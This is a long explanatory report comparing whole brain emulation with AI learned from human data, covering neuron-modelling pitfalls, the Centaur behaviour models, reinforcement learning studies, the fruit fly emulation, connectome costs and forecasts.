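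Lee was criticising a different method, simulating the parts to see what they did. Evolution provided no specification for proteins either, but it produced millions of working variants, and a machine could learn from them which combinations matter.

Someone could try the same approach with brains. A commenter on a post by Steven Byrnes suggested filling a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors and training an artificial network to behave like that mouse. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's weights from a scan of the mouse's brain. This would require little neuroscience, but researchers would need both a scan and a good working model for each of many mice. AlphaFold's task was also easier, because a protein's shape is a single answer that a laboratory can check. A copied brain has to keep responding sensibly to things that neither it nor its makers have seen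 before.

Hanson thought proteins were irrelevant because folding isn't signal processing and so wouldn't be expected to show decoupling. If he is right, neither the earlier failures nor AlphaFold's success is evidence about whether brain emulation can work.

### Is the program bigger than the emulator?

Tyler has a different objection to the analogy, which would apply even if we had a complete manual for the brain. People write emulators because most of the complexity is in the programs they want to run. Nobody would write one for the three-instruction computer just to add 7 and 5. The processor that Jonas and Kording studied has 56 kinds of instruction, and an emulator for it is worth writing because it can run many games.

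Tyler thinks that in the brain, by contrast, most of the complexity lies in the small parts and in the environment, because the large-scale organisation arises mostly from those parts organising themselves in response to their surroundings. He adds that the brain has no clean division between program and machine. On his view, anyone who had modelled the small parts would already have done most of the work.

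If each of the brain's 150 trillion connections took one byte to record, the wiring would fill 150,000 gigabytes. That is 200,000 times the size of the human genome, which holds about 0.75 gigabytes and has to specify every type of cell as well as the rest of the body. The difference would be largely because the adult brain's wiring reflects a lifetime of experience, and a scan would copy the results of that experience along with everything else.

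But a small amount of information can take a lot of effort to discover. Recording trillions of connections is expensive and repetitive, while a laboratory can spend years finding out what one gene does in one type of cell. Tyler's objection is stronger as a claim about research, that emulation saves work only if the rules cells follow are easier to discover than some other design for an intelligent machine.

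Hanson accepts that comparison in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* and bets that the cells are simpler. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for everything useful that a whole brain does, whereas emulation needs substitutes only for what cells do for the brain. If cells are simple, emulation could also use coarser scans and smaller computers. Hanson notes that the cells in the first stages of sight and hearing have proved fairly simple to model. He also argued that AI systems had managed only a small range of human tasks, so a system that did them all might have to be very complicated. That part of the argument is weaker now that a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

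A reader who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks disagreed with the bet. The lab found it easier to model a network of crude neurons than one neuron in detail. This doesn't quite answer Hanson, who needs only a neuron's signals, not all of its chemistry, but it leaves open how much of the chemistry is part of the signal.

### Four things that are easy to miss

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes thinks that people who tried to copy a brain without understanding it would leave out things they needed and be unable to find the mistake. He doesn't deny that a copy is possible in principle.

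His best documented example is milk release in rats. When a rat suckles her young, about 9,000 neurons in her brain fire together every five minutes or so, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that lets the milk flow. Between pulses, each cell fires only one to three times a second and out of step with the others. Researchers struggled to explain what synchronised the cells, because no synapses (the usual junctions between neurons) or direct electrical contacts linked them.

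*Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (Rossoni, Feng and colleagues, 2008) describes a model that reproduces the bursts, built using data from the previous 30 years. The cells release oxytocin from their dendrites, branches that normally receive signals. The oxytocin excites neighbouring cells, making them release more of it, while other chemicals dampen the cells' incoming signals. Suckling prepares the stores of oxytocin for release. The model has 48 cells whose dendrites meet in 12 bundles. It produces a burst about every four minutes, but only when the simulated young are suckling.

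This gives Hanson's view some support, because nobody programmed the bursts into the model. It produced them once the cells had the right properties. But a diagram of the synapses would not have shown how the cells communicate. Rossoni and colleagues also adjusted the model's settings until its bursts matched those recorded in rats, which they could do only because they knew what they were trying to reproduce. Byrnes argues here, as with the lobster's stomach rhythm, that the mechanism took decades to explain but what it does is easy to describe.

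Taste aversion shows that a cell's history can matter for hours. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, gave rats their first saccharin-sweetened drink, then made them ill with an injection one to 20 hours later. The rats learned to avoid the taste if the illness came up to eight hours after the drink, but not if it came 20 hours after. The aversion was stronger and lasted longer when the delay was three hours or less.

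The taste had chemically changed a protein in the taste area of the cortex. The change appeared within half an hour and was still there after three hours, but not after five. Blocking the protein 25 minutes after the drink weakened the aversion, even when the illness came five hours after the drink. Blocking it at four hours made no difference, so the later memory trace seems to need the protein to form but not to persist.

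A researcher who tested such cells for five seconds at a time would see identical inputs produce different results without knowing why. The cell may be responding to anything that happened in the previous five hours, a period 3,600 times as long as the test. The cell resembles the sealed box with a secret sequence of switches, except that the tester doesn't know the cell has a memory.

More recent work has added to the explanation without completing it. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025) reports that when mice feel ill, the neurons that signal illness reactivate the pattern for a recent flavour in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that silencing the same kind of neurons while an animal was tasting the flavour also prevented the aversion, but the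 researchers said they didn't know how those neurons contributed.

Memory may also depend on the cell's nucleus. Most neuroscientists, including Byrnes, think learning mainly changes the connections between neurons. But cells can also alter how readily they use a gene by attaching chemical marks to the DNA or changing how it is packed. Byrnes suspected this affects behaviour too much to ignore, and later experiments support him. *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression* (2025) reports that changing the marks at a single gene in the neurons that carried a memory was enough to control how strongly animals showed that they remembered, and that the effect could be reversed. *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling* (2026) reports lasting changes in how such neurons pack their DNA and in how their genes respond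 when the animal remembers.

These experiments don't show that the nucleus stores the memory's content. The connections could hold the content while the marks affect whether the animal can use it. For someone copying a brain, though, an unusable memory is almost as bad as a missing one, and a wiring diagram doesn't record the marks.

Byrnes's most general example is metabotropic receptors, slow-acting receptors that set off a chain of chemical reactions inside a neuron. They are harder to model than fast receptors, which let charged particles into or out of the cell at once. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on metabotropic receptors, understands that the reactions can have almost any effect over almost any length of time, including changing how the cell learns or which genes it uses. A modeller would have to discover these effects by experiment in every type of neuron that has such receptors.

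His other four examples are junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, small circuits that researchers have struggled to model for decades, a worm with only 302 neurons, and glia whose gene activity changes over hours. These examples cast doubt on the idea that the brain builds many different circuits from a few standard parts. Byrnes suggests that there may be about as many kinds of parts as kinds of circuits. If so, modelling all the parts would take almost as much work as understanding all the circuits.

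### When does a mismatch matter?

No model of a cell will match the real one exactly, so someone has to decide which errors are acceptable. This is difficult because the same error can matter for one input and not for another. Suppose a modeller studying the imaginary cell that keeps half of its previous state measures that fraction as 0.4 instead of 0.5. With an input of 6 at every step, the real cell fires on the third step and on every step after that. The model's state goes from 6 to 8.4 to 9.36 and approaches 10 without reaching it, so the model never fires. With an input of 12, both fire at every step.

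Whether the error matters therefore depends on which inputs the cell receives and what the rest of the brain does with its output. Someone who knew the cell was an alarm that responded only to strong inputs could ignore the error, but someone with only the cell's measurements would have to keep improving the model in case the error mattered. They would face the same problem with every other type of cell.

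The modeller could run the whole brain and see whether it behaves normally. Suppose there are 1,000 cell models, each with a 99.9% chance of being good enough. The chance that they all are is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the copy behaves strangely, any of the models could be responsible, and its confused behaviour would give few clues about which. Byrnes adds that a model that seems to match might not match closely enough, and that a modeller who doesn't know what a part is supposed to do can't tell.

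Hanson's lower standard helps because a copied brain could have many small faults and still replace a human worker. But to use that standard, the modeller has to know which faults would have only mild effects and which would do serious harm. Hanson expected most early copies to go mad or try to kill themselves because their makers had got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion.

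Sandberg and Bostrom's position is closer to Byrnes's than the slogan about copying without understanding suggests. They say a copier needs little understanding of the whole system and might reproduce intelligence without learning how it arises. But they also say emulating a brain requires some understanding of what its parts do, because researchers need it to recognise which data matter and to test their models. They propose practising on partial brains and small animals, where mistakes would be easier to trace.

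Behaviour may not be a sufficient test for anyone who wants a conscious copy. Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that beliefs seem to be defined by their role in thought and action, which a copied network might reproduce, but that this is less obvious for an experience such as seeing green. On that view, whether copying the wiring is enough for a conscious copy depends partly on which theory of consciousness is true. Someone who only wants the copy to do work could ignore this question.

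### The scan that both sides want

Byrnes disagrees with people who think a brain can be copied without being understood, but both would start by mapping a human connectome and collecting as much other information as possible. The others would then measure neurons until they could predict how each type responds, and run the resulting simulation. Byrnes would use the map to work out how the brain learns and makes decisions. If this revealed that the scan had missed something essential, he would go back and measure it before building the copy.

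The copiers' finished software would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, with the properties and connections of each. Byrnes's would contain learning procedures that a programmer could read, along with huge tables of numbers, taken from the scan, that held one person's memories and habits. He would prefer the copiers to succeed, because their version would be harder to tamper with. People who understood how a copied mind worked could give it a larger cortex or replace its natural drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

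Byrnes expects the scan to be the slow and expensive part, perhaps requiring warehouses full of microscopes, so he thinks it can begin before anyone settles whether a brain can be copied without being understood. A connectome would help both people trying to copy a brain without understanding it and people trying to understand one without running a copy.

The argument does affect what else the scan should record. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to attach coloured labels to many kinds of receptor while mapping the wiring. The contributor who describes it thinks the most likely way for it to fail is a shortage of distinguishable labels. Even a complete set would show only which receptors a cell has, not what they do there. Most detailed scanning methods also require cutting the brain into very thin slices, so if researchers later realised they should have recorded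 the marks on the DNA, they could scan another brain to learn how such marks work, but they couldn't recover those of the person they were trying to copy.

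## Is an AI trained on human writing built from scratch?

When people write, talk and make choices, their brains leave records that can be read without a scanner. Large language models learn from these records, which makes it hard to classify them as either reverse-engineered or built from scratch. Engineers invented the transformer without working out how the brain produces a sentence. But artificial neurons go back to what *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* calls "parallel distributed processing principles", which researchers developed to explain the brain, and people wrote nearly all the text that the first large models learned from.

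A language model starts with random weights. During training it receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* gives the example of "Better late than", after which a good model will probably assign a high probability to "never". If the model gives "never" a probability of 60%, its error is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. At 90% the error would be 0.11. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats over trillions of words. Memorising common phrases helps at first, but most long sentences are new, so the model does better if its weights also capture grammar and facts about the world.

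### Learning from another system's answers

Distillation means training one system on the inputs and outputs of another so that it behaves the same way. Usually both are neural networks, called the "student" and the "teacher". If the teacher gives a photograph an 80% chance of showing a wolf, 19% a dog and 1% a car, the student can learn that wolves look more like dogs than like cars, which it couldn't learn from the label "wolf" alone.

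The adding chip from earlier shows how much a student might recover. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 of the chip's 65,536 possible pairs of numbers. If it only stores those answers, it will guess the other 55,536 and get about one in 256 right, but if it learns to add modulo 256, it will get them all right. A small network has little room to store answers, so learning the rule may be the only way to reduce its error.

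In Marr's terms, the student has then recovered what the chip computes, but not necessarily how. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise learned arithmetic from text written by people who carry the 1, but it uses a different method.

### Cannell's mouse

Cannell, who had defended brain-like AI in 2010, wanted to apply distillation to animals. Replying to Byrnes in 2023 in the comments on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he accepted that a model built up from the details of cells would be far too complicated and expensive. But he argued that a large, informative set of inputs and outputs indirectly encodes the structure that produced it, and that a network trained on the set can recover part of that structure. On this view, a network that learns from captioned photographs is already partly distilling the visual systems of the people who wrote the captions.

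Cannell's example was the mouse surrounded by cameras, mentioned earlier with AlphaFold. The network imitating it would control a virtual mouse in a simulated copy of the laboratory. Cannell thought the distribution of receptors on the mouse's neurons was many levels removed from anything this required. Neuroscience wasn't strictly necessary either, though it could suggest a good network design and so make training affordable.

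The plan would record what the mouse sees and hears as well as what it does. Ordinary text is a poorer record because it leaves out most of the experiences that led to the writer's words. But even the mouse's record would have gaps. If the mouse never became ill after tasting something new, the recordings would contain no example of taste aversion, and the network could learn about it only from recordings of other mice.

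### What a diary leaves out

The gaps are a serious problem for copying a particular person, as Zanichelli and colleagues illustrated with the model that had to invent a childhood memory missing from the diary. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 60 years would produce about 11 million words, or 66 megabytes of plain text. The earlier estimate for a brain's wiring, 150,000 gigabytes, is over two million times as much, so many different brains could have written the same diary.

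The argument is much weaker against building a general AI from human writing. Millions of writers have different childhoods but share a language, a good deal of knowledge and many ways of reasoning. A model that learns from all their writing gets repeated evidence of what they have in common. It can translate a letter or fix a program without any one writer's childhood memories.

### Ten million choices

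In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested how closely a language model can match people by training one on human decisions. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and converted 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and which key they pressed. The data covered 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. To make the new model, called Centaur, the team left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict the key presses.

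The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 0.44, equivalent to giving a 64% probability to the choice the person made. The average error was 0.58 (56%) for Llama and 0.56 (57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data. In one, people chose among three options, while the closest experiments in training had offered two. Centaur's error was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model. When Centaur played through a different task using its own earlier choices, it scored about 54 points, close to people's score of about 53.

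Critics suspected that Centaur was using shortcuts. Liu and Ding (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A system that followed instructions would have answered J every time, but Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the earlier choices, it still beat those models on two.

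This shows that Centaur doesn't reliably follow instructions, but not that it ignores the experiment. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a broader test of eight smaller models, trained on the same data, across 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. The models had evidently been using those details, which Liu and Ding's misleading instruction left in place.

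Matching people's choices still doesn't show that Centaur makes them in the same way. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Ordinary language models also differed from people in *CogBattery* (2026). They repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed lists of three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first task didn't require the models to remember anything, because the digits stayed in their input text.

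Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, compare systems like Centaur to an aeroplane, which doesn't explain how birds fly. They found that other language models, given only a description of one of the tasks, could match people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Oh and Gobet also deny that their models are theories of the mind. They would use the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their own theories fall short.

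The original team did something like this with an experiment on choosing between products. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory missed, then revised the theory. The revised theory predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur and remained easy to understand. A model that copies people's behaviour can therefore help with reverse engineering even if nobody understands the model.

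*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a later study by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), shows how much of a model's resemblance to people comes from imitation. It compared models trained only to predict text with versions that companies had trained further as assistants or reasoners, using data that included 208,021 participants. The models without this further training predicted people better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, but for assistants they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. As the diary argument would suggest, telling a model a participant's age, education and other personal details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that individual.

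### Reading a brain through a language model

Other researchers compare language models with brains. They record brain activity while people listen to a story, and give the same words to a model. They then use part of the data to fit a statistical procedure that predicts the brain recordings from the model's internal numbers, and test it on the rest. The score is usually a correlation, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect.

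Training on language strongly affects these scores. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained to fill gaps in text with models trained to fill gaps in protein sequences. The worst text model scored 0.23, and no protein model scored above 0.03. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores rise with model size. *Centaur* (2024), an early version of the paper by Binz and colleagues, used brain recordings from 94 people who had each made 300 choices. The Centaur model's internal numbers predicted brain activity better than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data.

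Some researchers conclude that brains and language models share a method. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, people and GPT-2, an early language model, guessed the next word of a story. The correlation between human and model predictions rose from 0.46 with two words of context to 0.79 with a hundred. Recordings from inside the skull also seemed to contain information about a word before the listener heard it, as they would if the brain were constantly predicting.

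A simpler explanation for the recordings is that neighbouring words in a story are related, so activity caused by "salt" carries some information about "pepper" even if the brain isn't predicting anything. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* argues that these relationships are enough to produce the effect.

The scores have the same weakness as the classifier in the experiment with Marom's robot. The classifier relied on information that the robot didn't use to steer, and a model's internal numbers can likewise contain the same information as a brain without the model using it the way the brain does. The results are good evidence that learning from text recovers some of the distinctions brains make when they process language, but much weaker evidence that it recovers the brain's procedure.

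### Go with and without people

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of how much a machine needs human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves that strong human players made in about 30 million positions. It then improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and random play. After three days of playing itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games. DeepMind therefore also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was a weaker player.

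The human games therefore turned out to be unnecessary, and imitating them too closely was a disadvantage. They may have saved time, since the program that learned from people came first. AlphaGo Zero could do without them because the rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer can score millions of games without human help. English has no such rules, so a machine that had never encountered human writing couldn't learn by playing against itself that "dog" means a dog.

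### What rewards add to imitation

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can often check the answer. Companies now take models trained on text and train them further in these subjects. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A good test of how much these models still depend on human writing is whether this further training teaches them anything new.

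In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly didn't increase language models' reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any of a set number of attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds, leading by about 9 percentage points on one benchmark at 128 attempts.

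Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and reward training raises the chance to 80% on the first but reduces it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 40%. With 128 attempts at each, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.98^128). The trained model will almost certainly solve the first but never the second, so its average is 50%. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

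In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which decisions a model makes differently after reward training. Their small model solved 10% of 120 difficult competition problems before training and 19.3% after. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next words. The two differed about 4% of the time, and the substitutions raised the score to 18.4%. Just making the original model start with "Alright" raised its score from 10% to 13.2%.

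Zhang and colleagues' substitution experiment doesn't show that the original model already had 96% of the ability. A weak chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 might win many more games without having understood chess all along. The substitutions also changed what came next, nearly doubling the length of the answers.

Other researchers think reward training can create new abilities by combining old ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view with theory and experiments. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the usual method can miss such gains.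 A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, which is a reason to start with easier problems.

Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results don't set a limit for the much larger systems of 2026. The system that solved a Millennium Prize problem can't have copied a solution from its training text, because nobody had written one. It could still have learned most of the individual steps from mathematicians.

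### Which side can claim language models?

Language models are built from scratch if that only means building them without first decoding the brain. In that sense, Tyler was right to expect that engineers would succeed without reverse engineering, and language models belong on the list with aeroplanes and loudspeakers. But language models also need human language to train on. The Wright brothers could have built the Flyer in a world without birds, at least in principle. Engineers in a world without language might have invented the transformer, but they couldn't have trained a language model with it.

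If language models are partly copies of human output, their success supports Cannell's claim that having a working model speeds up the work. Engineers designed a general learning machine and gave it an enormous number of examples of what brains produce. People had already written these examples for other reasons, so engineers avoided most of the work of studying the brain itself. Neither side described this approach in the 2010 exchange. Cannell expected engineers to borrow the brain's design, and his critics expected them to come up with their own.

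This second reading is more informative because it helps predict where AI will still need people. Machines can improve on their human examples, and may eventually do without them, in fields where a computer can check the results, such as Go and much of mathematics. But engineers still need people to provide examples or grade the answers when the only test is whether people find an answer kind, funny or persuasive.

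## How far has each route got, and with how much effort?

By December 2026, AI built from scratch had proved famous theorems, while the most complete working copy of an animal's brain was of a fruit fly's, and the copy couldn't form memories. The comparison isn't fair, because AI has had vastly more people and money.

### Five nervous systems

To copy a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its neurons at work and a model that combines the two. This table compares the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and adds one later simulation for the mouse.

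| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half | 136 detailed neurons in a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but tracing unfinished in 2025 | 70,000–80,000, about once a second | Single circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Much of the brain, but rarely cell by cell | Nearly the whole brain |
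| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Up to a million, twice a second | Nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth | About 100 with one probe | 86 billion simplified neurons |

The worm is the best test of whether a wiring diagram is enough, because biologists have had the worm's diagram since 1986. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, used it to build a virtual worm, but signals went only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm couldn't react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, also sends signals back to the nervous system. It has 96 muscles and moves towards an attractive chemical in realistic zigzags. But its connection strengths never change, so it can't learn, whereas a real worm learns which smells lead to food.

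Modellers have enough computing power but lack the data to set the neurons' properties. Max Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Recording from a crawling worm is difficult because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, so microscopes lose track of the cells. One team pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for roughly 20 time steps, or about 14 seconds. The team estimated that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

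Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film most of the brain through a microscope. In one experiment they recorded over 70,000 neurons for about two hours while a fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They plan to map the same fish's wiring, which would show how structure and activity are related in a single animal. But the recordings are slow compared with the fastest neurons, which fire about 100 times for every picture the microscope takes.

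### A fly that can't remember

The best evidence that copying can work comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, joined by about 50 million connections taken from a real fly's wiring diagram. Each model neuron follows a simple rule, much like the imaginary cell in the earlier explanation of emulation.

Shiu's team had to fit only one number, which set how strongly every connection affected the next neuron. They chose it so that a motor neuron for feeding fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to other tastes, or what would happen if they silenced some neurons. Experiments on flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. This supports Hanson's bet that cells are simple, since every neuron in the model follows the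 same crude rule.

But the team tested only feeding and grooming, which depend on fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates some of them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also omits electrical junctions between cells, most effects of slow-acting chemicals, and learning.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a virtual fly's body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but can't form memories. It also reports that the fly's behaviour is 91% accurate, but that figure seems to come from the 2024 tests of the model without a body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the code for the brain but not for the new part, the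 link between brain and body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

Other researchers have made virtual flies walk and fly without copying a brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate the movements of real flies, and it learned to turn rapidly and keep its height over uneven ground. So even for a fly's body, a trained network can do some things that the copied brain hasn't yet been shown to do.

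The two approaches can also help each other. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons with the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion in scenes from an animated film. Training supplied the cell properties that the wiring diagram lacked, and many of the model's neurons then responded as their counterparts do in real flies. The model worked much less well when the team altered the wiring.

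The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly in three to eight years.

### Larger brains, thinner data

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Researchers recorded the activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain while the animal watched video clips, then mapped more than half a billion connections in that tissue (Princeton University, 2025). No comparable map exists for the other 99.8% of the mouse brain.

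Modellers therefore fill the gaps with averages. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used databases of cell types and of the links between regions, so the model doesn't copy any particular mouse. By this report's definitions, it is closer to a simulation than an emulation, however realistic its cells are.

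The human model is cruder still. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for AI. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity, so it would have taken about ten hours to run. The team inferred the wiring from scans of a team member's brain. Each point in the scans was a cube three millimetres wide, which on average holds nearly two million neurons. The team also gave each simulated neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

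Zanichelli and colleagues report that activity in this model correlated at 0.75 with the person's brain scans across the cortex. But the team had adjusted the model to fit such scans. Each scan also measures blood flow around a huge number of cells, so many different arrangements of neurons would probably fit equally well.

Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick conclude that measurement limits models of the human brain more than computing power does, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They expect models of individual people's brains to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics and scans of the whole brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists will spend five years collecting data to train Stanford's planned model of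 the human brain, and that others doubt whether it is feasible or would be useful.

### What a map costs

The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping all of a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's would cost $8.6 trillion.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, made a more careful estimate for the mouse. It put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading, in which people correct the computer's mistakes in tracing neurons, at $7–21 billion. The work might take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take five years and cost $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron.

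Most of that saving depends on new tracing methods. Researchers can swell brain tissue so that its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and label neurons with different combinations of proteins so that software can distinguish them. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops these labels, expected them to make whole-brain maps at least 100 times cheaper. Dividing Wellcome's total by 100 gives $72–213 million, so Schons's figure is plausible if the method works as well on a whole brain as its developers hope. They have demonstrated it on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, less than 1/40,000 of a mouse's brain.

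At $1.40 per neuron, a map of the human brain would cost about $120 billion. Proofreading it would be impossible by current methods. Experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Viren Jain of Google told BetaNews that a human map made with the methods of the time might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse map, told Zimmer (2025) that the human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

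A map is only part of an emulation. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. He guesses that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

### What invented AI could do by the end of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that an expert who had spent years on the problem said the proof used a completely new construction. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

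People who wanted AI to learn from the brain, such as Zador and colleagues, expected machines to have more trouble controlling a body. Machines are still weaker at this, but they have improved without copying an animal's brain. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a real humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

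Neither robot could do everything a person's body can, and a factory is much more predictable than a forest. But the virtual fly, which does have a copied brain, has so far shown only a few simple behaviours.

### The forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil correctly predicted roughly when machines would become good at conversation, but not how. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected reverse engineering of the brain to provide good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people in five-minute text conversations mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character, though Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind. The model had learned from text, and neuroscientists were still far from the understanding of the brain that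 he had predicted.

Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that he could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. Fifteen years later, the project's researchers described a 4.2-million-neuron model of part of a rat's cortex.

Hanson considered in 1994 what would happen if brain emulations came first, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he assumed that they would, probably within about a century. He had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5–10%. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. Progress since then has been much faster. Emulation could still arrive when he predicted, but it now looks very unlikely to come first.

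Sandberg and Bostrom were more cautious. In their 2008 roadmap, they suggested that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of cells' electrical behaviour were detailed enough, and that emulation of small mammals might come one or two decades earlier. Schons's dates are almost the same. The forecast hasn't failed, but its difficult part isn't due yet.

People often quote 2064 as the median forecast for whole brain emulation, the year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* attributes this figure to Sandberg alone. It probably comes from a later model in which Sandberg simulated many possible timetables, not from the roadmap or a survey of experts.

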